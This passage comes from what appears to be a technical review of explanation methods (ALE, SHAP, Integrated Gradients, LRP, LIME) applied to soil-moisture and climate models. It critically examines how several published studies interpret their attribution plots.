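The PDP's result is based mostly on combinations that rarely or never occur. Among records where $x_1$ is 2, about 95% have an $x_2$ between 0.93 and 2.67, but only about one in six of the $x_2$ values that the PDP pairs with $x_1 = 2$ lies in that range. The extrapolation causes no error here because the model is a known formula that holds everywhere. A random forest trained on the same records would have had little or no data on which to base its predictions for most of these combinations.

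The ALE curve can mislead in a different way. It has the same height at −2 and 2, but moving $x_1$ from −2 to 2 would raise the prediction by 7.2 for a record with $x_2 = 1.8$. An ALE curve adds up small changes calculated from different records, so it doesn't show how any one record's prediction would change over the whole range. Apley considered it unclear whether either curve means much on its own when two correlated inputs interact this strongly. ICE curves show the interaction directly, since each is a straight line through zero with its own slope.

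### The limits of ALE

**Interval width.** Wide intervals bring back impossible combinations of inputs and hide any bend inside them. Narrow intervals contain few records, so their averages are noisy. Splitting the 1,096 days at Haibei into 50 intervals would leave about 22 days in each. The noise also accumulates along the curve. If each interval's average has an independent error of 0.001 m³/m³, the difference between the two ends of a 50-interval curve has an error of about 0.007 m³/m³.

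Rain is an especially awkward input. If half the days are dry, half of the equally filled intervals have no width, and software has to merge them. The last interval may then run from a moderately wet day to the largest storm on record. The ALE curve has only one step across that interval, so it cannot show whether additional rain stops wetting the soil beyond some amount.

Two later variants deal with part of this problem. Differential ALE (DALE) uses the model's slope at each record instead of the difference in predictions between interval edges, so it requires a smooth model and does not work with trees. Robust and heterogeneity-aware ALE (RHALE) chooses the interval widths automatically and shows how much the local effects vary within each interval. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) extends ALE to statistical inference, which matters because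 a curve alone does not show how uncertain it is.

The line on a one-input plot is equally thick over an interval with five records and one with five hundred, so it doesn't show where data are sparse. This is a bigger problem in two-input plots, which spread the same records over more cells. The Haibei tutorial divides day of year and soil temperature into a nine-by-nine grid, and many of the 81 cells contain no days. The software must leave these cells blank or fill them from their neighbours. Apley's plots mark them in black, which is good practice.

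When $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.99, the values of $x_2$ that accompany a given $x_1$ have a standard deviation of only 0.14. An ALE interval of width 0.2 is wider than that, so moving a record from one edge to the other can take it outside the data. The data also contain little information for separating the effects of the two inputs. Huang and colleagues rightly describe ALE as more reliable than PDPs for correlated inputs, but it can still mislead when the correlation is this high.

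**Hidden interactions.** In the product example, the average prediction is 0.9, and each input's ALE curve has a height of 1.35 at 2. For a record where both inputs are 2, these add up to 3.6, close to the true prediction of 4. For a record where $x_1$ is 2 and $x_2$ is −2, the sum is again 3.6, but the true prediction is −4. The one-input curves summarize the model reasonably well where records are common but very poorly elsewhere.

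### Organic carbon in France and soil moisture at a station

Wadoux and Molnar gave an early demonstration of these plots on soil. They trained a random forest on 2,947 topsoil samples with 29 inputs, and plotted the effect of elevation on organic carbon in three ways: a PDP, an ALE plot and a smooth curve through the Shapley values. All three curves fell steeply at first and then rose steadily from about 250 metres. Above 900 metres, however, the PDP levelled off, the ALE curve kept rising and the Shapley curve fell.

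All three plots used the same model and samples, so the disagreement comes from the methods. Wadoux and Molnar advise caution above 1,000 metres, where there were few samples. The agreement at lower elevations is more persuasive, because the methods treat correlated inputs differently and could easily have disagreed there too.

Their two-input ALE plot of elevation and rainfall is easy to misread, even for specialists. They interpret it as showing that carbon increases with rainfall below 250 metres and decreases with rainfall above that elevation. But the plot shows only the interaction between the two inputs, not their separate effects, so it doesn't establish the decrease. Carbon might still increase with rainfall at high elevations, only less steeply, and their two-input PDP shows carbon generally increasing with both inputs.

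Feini Huang and colleagues used a similar combination of plots in their 2023 study in *Environmental Modelling and Software*, which identified soil temperature as the dominant control on soil moisture. After selecting inputs and training a model, they examined soil temperature with SHAP, ICE curves and an ALE plot. They added a two-input ALE plot of soil temperature and latent heat, the energy that evaporation carries away from the surface. In a later review, they present this analysis as a worked example of good practice.

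Combining the plots is sensible because ICE curves can show days that depart from the average, and the two-input plot can show whether the effect of temperature depends on evaporation. If ICE and ALE curves agree, impossible combinations of inputs are probably not producing the result. But all of the methods describe the same fitted model, so their agreement can't show whether other models need soil temperature or whether it causes the outcome being predicted.

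When a model receives past soil moisture, that input also tends to outrank all the others. In the random forest from Huang and colleagues' Haibei tutorial, the previous day's moisture has a permutation importance of 0.98, while soil temperature has only 0.0004, less than the variation between shuffles. That forest may differ from the model in the 2023 study, but in a day-ahead model that has yesterday's moisture, "dominant" could only mean dominant among the remaining inputs.

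Effect plots can obscure the size of an effect because plotting software usually stretches the vertical axis to fit the curve. A soil-temperature effect of 0.001 m³/m³ can look as large as one of 0.1 m³/m³, so readers should check the axis scale before interpreting the curve's shape.

### Reading a threshold from a curve

Many researchers draw effect plots to find thresholds, such as a soil-moisture level below which plants cut their water use. They look for the value where the curve bends, jumps or goes flat. Huang and colleagues list the detection of critical thresholds among the hydrological insights from explanation methods, and cite Ding and colleagues' 2025 analysis of groundwater storage in Africa as a recent example.

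A centred curve crosses zero where the input's accumulated effect equals its average over the dataset. This crossing is not a threshold, and it moves if the dataset changes. In the product example, the ALE curve crosses zero at −1 and 1, although the model has no threshold at either value.

Trees can also produce bends and jumps that don't occur in the soil. Suppose soil moisture falls steadily as temperature rises, but the dataset has no records between 4 and 8 °C. A tree that splits in this gap will usually do so halfway, at 6 °C, and its curve will drop suddenly there. Averaging hundreds of trees smooths out steps at different temperatures, but every tree's data has this gap, so most of the trees have a step near 6 °C.

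Tree models' predictions also become constant at both ends of an input's range, because the trees have no splits beyond the last records. This looks just like saturation. In Wadoux and Molnar's random forest, the ICE curves for two very different locations, cropland in Beauce and pine forest in the Landes, both levelled off at an elevation of around 1,000 metres, where the samples ran out. Missing samples explain the plateau better than any change in how mountain soils store carbon.

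A few checks will catch most of these artefacts. The simplest is to mark the observed values along the horizontal axis and disregard bends where there are few of them. A researcher can also move the interval edges and retrain the model on resampled data to see whether the bend stays in the same place. If it appears at 8 °C in one run and 14 °C in the next, the data are not enough to locate a threshold. ICE curves can help show whether a bend in the average may come from a small group of unusual sites.

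Fitting a different type of model is also useful. Wadoux and Molnar trained a linear regression on the same samples, and its root-mean-square error was 21.65 g/kg, against 21.19 for the random forest. The regression's curves are straight lines, so the bends in the forest's curves together reduced the error by at most about 2%. A real threshold could still exist in a small part of the range, where it would barely affect the overall error. To show such a threshold, a researcher would have to compare the two models on samples from either side of it.

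## Dividing one prediction among its inputs with Shapley values

Effect plots average over many records, so they can be badly wrong about a single record when inputs interact. SHAP attributions explain one prediction at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 for sharing the gains of a joint venture among its members. SHAP treats a soil-moisture model's inputs as the members and its prediction as the gains to be shared.

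### Sharing out the effect of rain and clay

Suppose a model's prediction at the baseline is 20% moisture (0.20 m³/m³). Given only a field's recent rain, the prediction is 26%. Given only its clay soil, it is 24%, and given both, it is 34%. Rain and clay together add 14 percentage points, but the amount that each adds depends on which comes first:

| Order | Rain adds | Clay adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, then clay | 26 − 20 = 6 | 34 − 26 = 8 |
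| Clay, then rain | 34 − 24 = 10 | 24 − 20 = 4 |
| Average | 8 | 6 |

The Shapley values are the averages, 8 points for rain and 6 for clay, which sum to 14. Rain adds 6 points on its own, and clay adds 4. The other 4 points come from their interaction (clay may hold rain that would drain through sand), and the method gives half to each input.

For a model with a set $N$ of $p$ inputs, let $v(S)$ be the prediction when only the inputs in the subset $S$ are present. The contribution of input $j$ is

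$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what $j$ adds to the inputs already in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $j$. With two inputs, both weights are one half, as in the table.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing the total that has all four of these properties:

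- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal contributions.
- Null player: an input that never changes the prediction gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model's prediction is the sum of two other models' predictions, its contributions are the sums of theirs. The contributions for a random forest are therefore the averages of those for its trees.

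Lundberg and Lee proved a similar uniqueness result for explanations of machine-learning models. One of their conditions, consistency, requires that an input's contribution not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs.

People often misread a Shapley value as the effect of removing an input. In the example, rain contributes 8 points, but removing it would lower the prediction by 10 points, from 34% to 24%. Shapley values also don't show whether inputs interact. A model that predicts 20% with neither input, 28% with rain alone, 26% with clay alone and 34% with both has no interaction, yet rain and clay still contribute 8 and 6 points.

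### Filling in the absent inputs

The uniqueness result takes the value of every combination as given. But a trained model needs all its inputs, so a researcher has to decide what "rain without clay" means. SHAP usually fills the gap from a background dataset, such as a sample of the training records:

1. Keep the field's own rainfall.
2. Replace its clay content with the clay content of a background record.
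3. Run the model.
4. Repeat this for every background record and average the predictions.

With $m$ background records $b^{(1)}, \dots, b^{(m)}$, this gives

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f\big(x_S,\; b^{(i)}_{\setminus S}\big)$$

When $S$ contains only rain, $v(S)$ equals the rainfall PDP at the field's own rainfall, provided both are calculated from the same records. SHAP therefore shares the PDP's weakness, because it too can pair a July soil temperature with January sunshine. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) acknowledges that both its own method and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, assume the inputs are independent. Conditional Shapley values instead fill in the missing inputs with values that are likely given those in $S$, but this creates other difficulties.

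SHAP improves on the PDP for individual records. The earlier model, which multiplies two standardized inputs with a correlation of 0.9, has flat PDPs and an average prediction of 0.9. For a record where both inputs are 2, SHAP gives each a contribution of 1.55, and 0.9 + 1.55 + 1.55 = 4, which is the model's prediction. For a record with values of 2 and −2, each contribution is −2.45, and 0.9 − 2.45 − 2.45 = −4, which also matches the model. The first input is 2 in both records, but its contribution is positive in one and negative in the other, which no one-input curve can show.

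### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and the versions for neural networks

The number of combinations doubles with each added input. A model with 11 inputs has 2,048 combinations, and an LSTM that receives eight variables on each of four days has 32 inputs and about 4.3 billion combinations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so no known general method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. Most software therefore uses an approximation or takes advantage of the model's structure.

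KernelSHAP works with any model. It evaluates a sample of the combinations and fits a linear equation to the results, with one coefficient for each input. A combination of $s$ inputs has the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{s}\,s\,(p-s)}$$

so combinations with very few or nearly all of the inputs count most. The fit must match the baseline and the full prediction exactly. In the rain-and-clay example, the coefficients have to sum to 14 while staying as close as possible to the separate effects of 6 and 4. The best fit raises both by 2, giving 8 and 6 again. With many inputs, the software can try only a small fraction of the combinations, so the coefficients vary somewhat from run to run.

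TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for random forests and boosted trees without listing every combination of inputs. When a tree splits on an absent input, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the number of training records that went each way. Higgs and colleagues point out that the baseline in this mode is arguably implicit, because it comes from the training data stored in the trees. TreeSHAP can also use a separate background dataset. The two modes can give different values for the same forest, so the values are exact only for the chosen way of filling in absent inputs.

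Deep SHAP, a version for neural networks, calculates contributions for small parts of the network and passes them back layer by layer to the inputs. The results approximate Shapley values, and their accuracy depends on the network.

### From many attributions to one ranking

To rank inputs over a whole dataset, researchers usually average the absolute SHAP values over its $n$ records:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\phi_j^{(i)}\big|$$

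Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative contributions from largely cancelling, but loses the sign. A SHAP summary plot keeps the sign by drawing a dot for every record. Each dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the input was high or low, so a reader can see whether high rainfall goes with positive contributions.

Combining SHAP values across outputs can also hide which output an input affects. In the Lorenz-63 experiment, Higgs and colleagues added up absolute SHAP values over the network's three outputs and found that the variable $y$ mattered most. The values for each output showed that this came largely from $y$'s influence on the forecast of $z$. A soil model that predicts moisture at five depths therefore needs a separate ranking for each depth.

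A similar problem arises when a model uses inputs from several days. If one day's soil temperature adds 0.020 m³/m³ to a prediction and the next day's subtracts 0.015, the net contribution is 0.005, but the absolute values sum to 0.035. A chart that sums absolute values can therefore rank soil temperature near the top even though its contributions mostly cancel.

SHAP rankings also don't measure how much each input improves accuracy. If a model uses an input to memorize noise in the training data, that input can have a sizeable SHAP score even on test data, where its permutation importance would be close to zero.

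### The baseline sets the question

A SHAP value explains a difference from a baseline, so changing the baseline changes the value. This is true even of a model simple enough to read directly. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, give the example of a linear model in which each input $x_i$ has a weight $w_i$. The contribution of an input is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \hat x_i)$$

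where $\hat x_i$ is its baseline value. The more familiar answer, $w_i x_i$, quietly assumes a baseline of zero.

Suppose a soil-moisture model lowers its prediction by 0.004 m³/m³ for each additional °C, and a field is at 25 °C in August. Temperature contributes −0.052 m³/m³ when the baseline is the yearly average of 12 °C, but only −0.008 m³/m³ when it is the August average of 23 °C. The first value helps explain why the field is drier than its yearly average, and the second why it is drier than usual for August.

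Mamalakis and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a network that estimates global temperature. They used 80 runs of a climate model covering 1850 to 2100. From a map of one year's surface temperature in a single run, with 10,512 grid cells, the network estimated that year's global mean temperature averaged over all the runs. Averaging removes most of the natural variability of individual runs, so the network had to pick out the change caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. It trained on 70 runs, and its average error on the other ten was 0.068 °C.

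For one run's 2022 map, the network predicted 15.4 °C. The researchers explained this single prediction against four baselines:

| Baseline map | Prediction for the baseline | Difference to divide | Regions with the largest contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
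| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

Changing the baseline from zero to 1850–1880 makes the Himalayas prominent on the map, while much of the deep tropics stops being prominent. Deep SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method based on the network's gradients, gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline, so the differences came from the baseline and not the method. A researcher who compared the two methods using different baselines could easily have blamed the methods.

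Mamalakis and colleagues interpret the zero-baseline map as evidence that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the globe above freezing. The map does not establish this, because many tropical cells are more than 20 degrees above the baseline and would receive large contributions even if the network weighted every region equally. Zero is also an odd baseline here, because no map in the training or test data resembled a planet at 0 °C everywhere.

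The 1850–1880 comparison shows how an attribution map differs from a map of warming. The high latitudes warmed a great deal in the simulation but contributed almost nothing to the prediction. The researchers suggest that temperatures there vary so much naturally that they were unreliable indicators of global change, so the network relied on them little. This is plausible, and it means the map shows which regions the network used to make its prediction, not which regions made the planet warmer.

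They think having several possible baselines is useful as long as researchers state which one they used. They observed that geoscientific papers typically did not discuss the baseline.

### Attributions that look physically wrong

SHAP values can reveal unexpected relationships in a soil-moisture model, but the reasons for them may be hard to find. In *A comprehensive study of deep learning for soil moisture prediction*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared ten neural networks at 30 ground stations and five depths, from 5 centimetres to one metre. They trained a separate model for each station and depth. The networks forecast soil moisture one, three and seven days ahead from six weather variables, soil temperature and soil moisture over four days.

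Among the three basic designs, the LSTM was the most accurate, followed by a convolutional network and then a Transformer, which weighs how relevant different days are to each other. Two modified LSTMs were more accurate than all three. The basic LSTM also had lower errors than a random forest, although the forest received only one day of inputs.

Wang and colleagues published SHAP plots for all ten networks, using test records from one station, Monahans-6-ENE in Texas, at a depth of 5 centimetres. In the convolutional network and the LSTM, a higher soil temperature on one of the input days went with a higher moisture prediction. The researchers call this relationship "contrary to the facts" and conclude that the networks had learned an incorrect correlation.

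The SHAP plot supports only the first part of this, that the networks' predictions rose with that input. The relationship could be sensible for at least two reasons. Rain often cools the ground, so a network may use a fall in temperature between two days as a sign of recent rain. Its prediction would then rise with the earlier day's temperature and fall with the later day's, without treating warm soil as wet soil. West Texas also gets much of its rain in the warmer months, so warmth and moisture may go together over the year at this station. Adding up the temperature contributions across the four days would help test the first explanation, and plotting the station's measurements by season would test the second.

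Wang and colleagues also found that the convolutional network had a wider range of SHAP values than the LSTM or the Transformer, which they take as a sign of greater capacity to express features. But the contributions for a record must add up to its prediction minus the baseline. If two networks make similar predictions from the same baseline, wider values in one mean that its contributions offset each other more, as may happen when a network assigns opposite effects to correlated inputs. The Transformer relied most on recent days, which the researchers considered more realistic, but it was the least accurate of the three basic designs, so at this station a plausible SHAP plot did not show which network predicted best.

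### From attributions to claims about soil

Other studies use SHAP to make claims about soil moisture itself. *An Interpretable Machine Learning Framework* (2025) covers all of Iran, divided into 609 catchments, from April 2015 to March 2023. A random forest estimated surface moisture from 11 inputs, including rainfall, solar radiation, clay content, distance from water bodies and a satellite index of green vegetation. The target values came from a SMAP product, which the researchers chose after comparing three datasets with measurements from 42 ground stations. On a random 20% test set, $R^2$ was 0.89 in winter, 0.83 in spring, 0.70 in summer and 0.75 in autumn. These figures may be too high, because a random split can put very similar catchments and months in both the training and test data.

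Rain had the largest SHAP values in winter and autumn. In spring the vegetation index came first, followed by distance from water, clay and organic matter. In summer the order was distance from water, clay, potential evapotranspiration (how much water the weather could evaporate if the soil never ran dry), vegetation and organic matter.

The study then grouped catchments with similar SHAP values, which revealed some patterns that the national rankings had hidden. In winter, rain contributed most in north-western and western Iran, while distance from water contributed most near the Persian Gulf and the Caspian Sea. Distance from water also contributed most in another winter group, but with the opposite sign. A national average of absolute values would not have distinguished these two groups.

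The paper concludes that climate mainly influences soil moisture in winter and autumn, while vegetation and soil characteristics matter most in spring and summer. Even as a description of the model, this conclusion does not fit the summer ranking very well. Distance from water ranked first, and the paper itself links it to humidity, a climatic influence. Potential evapotranspiration, which ranked third, is also climatic.

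The conclusion needs more support as a claim about soil. Rain may rank lower in summer only because so little of it falls. If most catchments are dry, their rainfall is close to the seasonal average and the SHAP values are small, even if a storm would wet the soil as much as it does in winter. Whether this explains the ranking depends on the baseline, which the paper's description of SHAP does not specify. The vegetation index is also hard to interpret as an influence on soil moisture, because plants are greener where the soil is already moist.

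The paper describes SMAP as measuring surface moisture directly, but the paper's prediction target is SMAP's Level 4 product, which combines satellite readings with a land model driven by rainfall and other weather data. As with ERA5-Land, some of the contribution credited to rain may therefore come from the land model.

In *Understanding Seasonal Variability of Soil Moisture Patterns with Explainable Machine Learning*, Colin A and Singh (2026) explained a random forest trained on satellite soil moisture across India. They call rain the "dominant controlling driver" during the monsoon over nearly 70% of the area, across semi-arid and sub-humid regions. In arid regions outside the monsoon, the leading inputs were the daily range of surface temperature and the evaporative fraction (the share of available energy that goes into evaporation). Both help estimate soil moisture, but dry soil widens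 the daily temperature range and reduces evaporation, so their rank is weak evidence that they control soil moisture.

SHAP values are easier to connect to a physical process when the process is fully known, as in a simulation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for scaling* trains an LSTM on data from a physical model of water flow through a 3.5-square-kilometre mountain watershed in the Yangtze basin. The simulation produced minute-by-minute data for 12 days at 3,203 points. The LSTM learned to predict the speed of water through the top metre of soil in three directions, using rainfall, soil properties and moisture at each point and its neighbours. It was trained on nine days of data and tested on three. Most of its scores exceeded 0.8 on the Nash–Sutcliffe scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

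The SHAP values came from Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data. Grouping points by how their SHAP values changed during one storm gave three clusters, which corresponded roughly to the channel, the land beside it and the hillslopes. The researchers chose three clusters partly because that number better represented the watershed's physical differences, so the match is not fully independent of those differences. Some hillslope points were also grouped into the channel cluster.

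The steep rise in soil moisture's contribution occurred in the cluster beside the channel, mainly in the predictions of sideways flow, and coincided with a sudden rise in the stream. The paper interprets this rise in contribution as the moment when separate wet areas joined into continuous paths to the outlet, a condition called hydrologic connectivity.

Two further results support this interpretation. Average soil moisture in the cluster rose only gradually, so the jump probably reflects a change in how the LSTM responded to moisture, not only wetter inputs. In the physical model, water in the main channel was not fully connected until after the jump. But both results concern the simulation, and the SHAP analysis covers only one storm in one small, humid watershed. Earlier field observations there showed a similar threshold between slow and fast flow, which makes it more likely that the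 real watershed behaves this way. The researchers propose refining the LSTM with field measurements, which would allow a more direct test.

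## Attribution maps for climate fields and time series

A chart of Shapley values works well for a soil-moisture model with a dozen inputs. But a model that forecasts from a map of ocean temperatures may have thousands of inputs, one for each grid cell, and an LSTM that receives eight weather variables for each of the past 365 days has 2,920. For models with this many inputs, researchers usually draw the explanation as an attribution map, with a value for every cell, or as a timeline, with a value for every day.

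Shuffling works poorly on inputs of this size. Shuffling each of 3,000 cells ten times means running the model on the whole test set 30,000 times. Most of the scores would also be close to zero, because neighbouring cells carry much the same information. Neural networks allow a faster method. Training software already calculates how a network's error responds to small changes in each weight, and a single run of much the same calculation gives the prediction's response to small changes in each input.

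### Gradients and contributions

The gradient of an input is the slope of the prediction as that input changes and the others stay fixed:

$$G_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient measures how much the prediction would change if the input rose slightly, so it is a sensitivity rather than an attribution. For rain, its unit is m³/m³ per millimetre, while an attribution has the same unit as the prediction, m³/m³.

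Input×Gradient converts the slope into a contribution by multiplying it by the input's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

This estimates how much the input contributes compared with a value of zero, assuming the slope is constant from zero to the actual value.

Integrated Gradients drops that assumption. It moves in a straight line from a baseline $\hat x$ to the actual input in $m$ small steps, and averages the slopes along the way:

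$$\phi_i = (x_i - \hat x_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\hat x + \frac{k}{m}(x-\hat x)}$$

With enough steps, the contributions add up to the prediction minus the model's prediction for the baseline. Like SHAP, the method therefore explains a prediction relative to a baseline, and its results depend just as much on which baseline is used.

Suppose a network's soil-moisture prediction rises by 0.002 m³/m³ for each millimetre of rain in the past week, up to 40 mm, and then stops rising. The methods give these results for three fields:

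| Rain this week | Gradient (per mm) | Input×Gradient | Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 mm | Integrated Gradients, baseline 20 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 30 mm | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 60 mm | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

At 60 mm, more rain would make no difference, so the gradient is zero even though rain is the reason the prediction is high. Input×Gradient is therefore also zero. It also assigns zero contribution to rain in the dry week, when the lack of rain may be the main reason for a low prediction. Showing the effect of missing rain requires a baseline that includes some rain.

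### Passing the prediction back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the prediction and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to the signals they sent. It then divides each neuron's share in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. The result shows which inputs supplied the signals that produced the prediction.

The simplest version is the z-rule. If neuron $i$ has the value $x_i$ and its connection to neuron $j$ in the next layer has the weight $w_{ij}$, the signal it sends is $z_{ij} = w_{ij}x_i$. With $z_j$ for the total arriving at neuron $j$ (including a constant called the bias), the relevance $R_i$ of neuron $i$ is

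$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 0.06 and receives +0.09 from rain and −0.03 from temperature. The z-rule gives rain 0.09 and temperature −0.03. But if the signals nearly cancel, their sum $z_j$ is close to zero and the shares become very large. The α1β0 rule avoids this by counting only the positive signals, so rain gets the whole 0.06 and temperature gets nothing. A composite rule uses α1β0 in a network's convolutional layers and the z-rule in the rest.

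LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, doesn't need access to the network's weights. To explain a forecast made from an ocean map, a researcher switches random patches of the map off, runs the model on each altered map and fits a simple model $g$, usually linear, to the results. The fit minimizes

$$\sum_k \pi(z_k)\,\big(f(z_k) - g(z_k)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $z_k$ is an altered map, $\pi(z_k)$ is a weight that is larger for maps closer to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ simple. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. They answer the question of which patches matter to a linear approximation of the model near this map. If the model is strongly curved even there, the approximation is poor and so is the explanation. KernelSHAP also fits a linear equation in this way, but its weights come from Shapley's formula.

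### Forecasting corn-belt soil moisture from the Pacific

Wikle and colleagues tried several of these methods on forecasts of monthly soil moisture, made three months ahead, at 1,125 points in the US corn belt. The main inputs were sea-surface temperature anomalies (departures from the usual temperature for the month) at 3,186 points in the Pacific. The records began in 1948, and the researchers kept 2014 to 2021 for testing. They were especially interested in forecasting May from February, because soil moisture at certain stages of growth strongly affects the maize harvest.

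There is a physical reason to expect some success. During El Niño, unusually warm water in the central and eastern tropical Pacific shifts atmospheric circulation and changes the weather over North America for months.

The inputs far outnumbered the roughly 790 training months, so some models used a compressed ocean map. The linear model received 21 large-scale temperature patterns, and the boosted trees received summaries of 75 ocean clusters. The table gives each model's reduction in squared error compared with persistence, which forecasts no change from three months earlier. A negative number means the model did worse than persistence.

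| Model | All months | May | Explanation | Ocean regions that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 43% | 27% | Shuffling clusters of cells | Off the west coasts of North and South America; a patch east of Japan |
| Linear model | 43% | 27% | Coefficients | North Pacific at 20–40°N (negative); off California (positive) |
| Boosted trees | 34% | 2% | Shapley values | South-central Pacific; central tropical Pacific; coast of South America |
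| Fully connected network | −43% | −94% | Warming one cell at a time | Tropical Pacific off South America; west coast of Mexico |
| Convolutional network | −22% | −69% | LIME | Off Oceania; central tropical Pacific; coasts of the Americas |
| Convolutional network | −22% | −69% | Shapley values | Much the same, but smoother |

The central tropical Pacific and the South American coast recur across the maps, which fits what climate scientists know about El Niño. But Wikle and colleagues compared the maps by eye, and most pairs of maps differ in both the model and the method. The two maps for the convolutional network come closest to a direct comparison of explanation methods. LIME and Shapley values highlighted similar regions there, though the LIME map was patchier. For the linear model, only shuffling highlighted an area of the southern ocean, and only the coefficients highlighted a band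 from the central Pacific to North America.

The skill scores limit what any of these maps can show about the climate. Unlike the linear model and the boosted trees, the two networks in the table did not receive soil moisture from three months earlier. Persistence uses exactly that information, so the networks were at a disadvantage. Adding past soil moisture to the convolutional network raised its score for all months from −22% to 4%. For a model that receives only ocean data, the historical average for the month is a fairer reference. Compared with that average, the convolutional network cut the squared error for May by 13%, so it had learned something from the ocean. The fully connected network did 1% worse than the average, so there is little reason to look for physical mechanisms in its map.

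The linear model's 43% does not measure the value of ocean temperatures either. Suppose the soil's departures from its seasonal average three months apart have a correlation of 0.5. Without any ocean data, a forecast that halves the current departure has a squared error 25% lower than one that keeps it unchanged. The linear model could learn this adjustment, and it also had a separate constant for each month. Refitting it without the ocean data would show how much of the 43% remained. The shuffling results suggest much of it might remain, since most ocean locations had a model reliance of 1 or less.

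The Shapley maps for May 2016, after a strong El Niño, are also less convincing than they look. For both the trees and the convolutional network, they show large attributions across the tropical Pacific. That region was far from average in February 2016, so, like the tropics in the zero-baseline temperature map, it would have stood out even in a model that gave every region the same weight.

By contrast, the fully connected network's map for 2014 highlighted the El Niño region, which puzzled the researchers because there was no El Niño that spring. The test added one standard deviation of warmth to each cell and measured the change in error, so it was closer to a sensitivity than an attribution. A model can be sensitive to warmth in the tropical Pacific even in a year when the region is not warm. The result was also fragile, because the region mattered less when the researchers compressed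 the ocean map into 60 patterns before training.

### Tracing a prediction back through the year

For an LSTM, the same methods assign a contribution to each day's weather. Researchers can also apply them to the network's internal memory. In an early example, *NeuralHydrology* (2019) applied Integrated Gradients to one memory cell of an LSTM trained on a river basin. Precipitation in freezing weather increased the magnitude of the cell's value, as it would a store of snow. This suggests that the cell represents snow storage, but the researchers selected cells that correlated with known hydrological quantities, so some resemblance was likely.

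Zhao, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning evaporative fraction with memory*, applied this approach to evaporation. They trained an LSTM to predict the daily evaporative fraction at 90 sites where instruments on towers measure the exchange of heat and water vapour between land and air. The inputs were rain, sunshine, air temperature, wind, the dryness of the air and leaf area, along with fixed properties such as soil and vegetation type. The model's median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency across the sites was 0.63.

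Like the soil-moisture network for China, this network did not take past soil moisture as an input and had to infer it from the weather, so rain from months earlier could affect its predictions.

The researchers used Expected Gradients to measure the influence of past weather. Rain and the dryness of the air were the most influential inputs in grassland, savanna and open shrubland, while air temperature was the most influential in deciduous, needleleaf and mixed forests. Past conditions had a stronger influence in evergreen broadleaf forests and savannas than in grasslands.

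Zhao (2026), in *How long does an ecosystem remember the weather?*, describes one prediction for 2 August 2014 at Tonzi Ranch, a woody savanna in California. The network's prediction still depended visibly on rain that fell about 175 days earlier, in early February. California gets most of its rain in winter, and deep roots could reach some of that water in August. But the network could also have used winter rain followed by months of drought to identify late summer in a Mediterranean climate, when evaporation is usually low. Comparing August predictions at the same site after wet and dry winters would help separate these explanations.

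Zhao and colleagues found that longer memory was associated with deeper roots in several groups of ecosystems, though not in all. The evidence is thin for some vegetation types, since only four of the 90 sites are evergreen broadleaf forests, compared with 18 grasslands. The rooting depths are also values for plant species, not measurements taken at the towers. Zhao and colleagues say that the attributions do not establish causation and suggest using them to decide where to make field observations, which seems right.

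### A benchmark with known answers

None of these studies could check its attributions against the correct ones, because nobody knows what they are for a real climate. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, got around this by inventing a climate:

1. They generated a million artificial maps of ocean temperature anomalies, each with 458 cells. Nearby and distant cells were correlated just as they are in real observations.
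2. They gave each cell its own function $C_i$, made of straight segments with five bends, and set $C_i(0) = 0$. Neighbouring cells had similar functions.
3. They calculated the target by adding up the results:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458})$$

4. They trained a network on 900,000 of the maps and tested it on the rest.
5. They correlated each method's attribution map with the true one.

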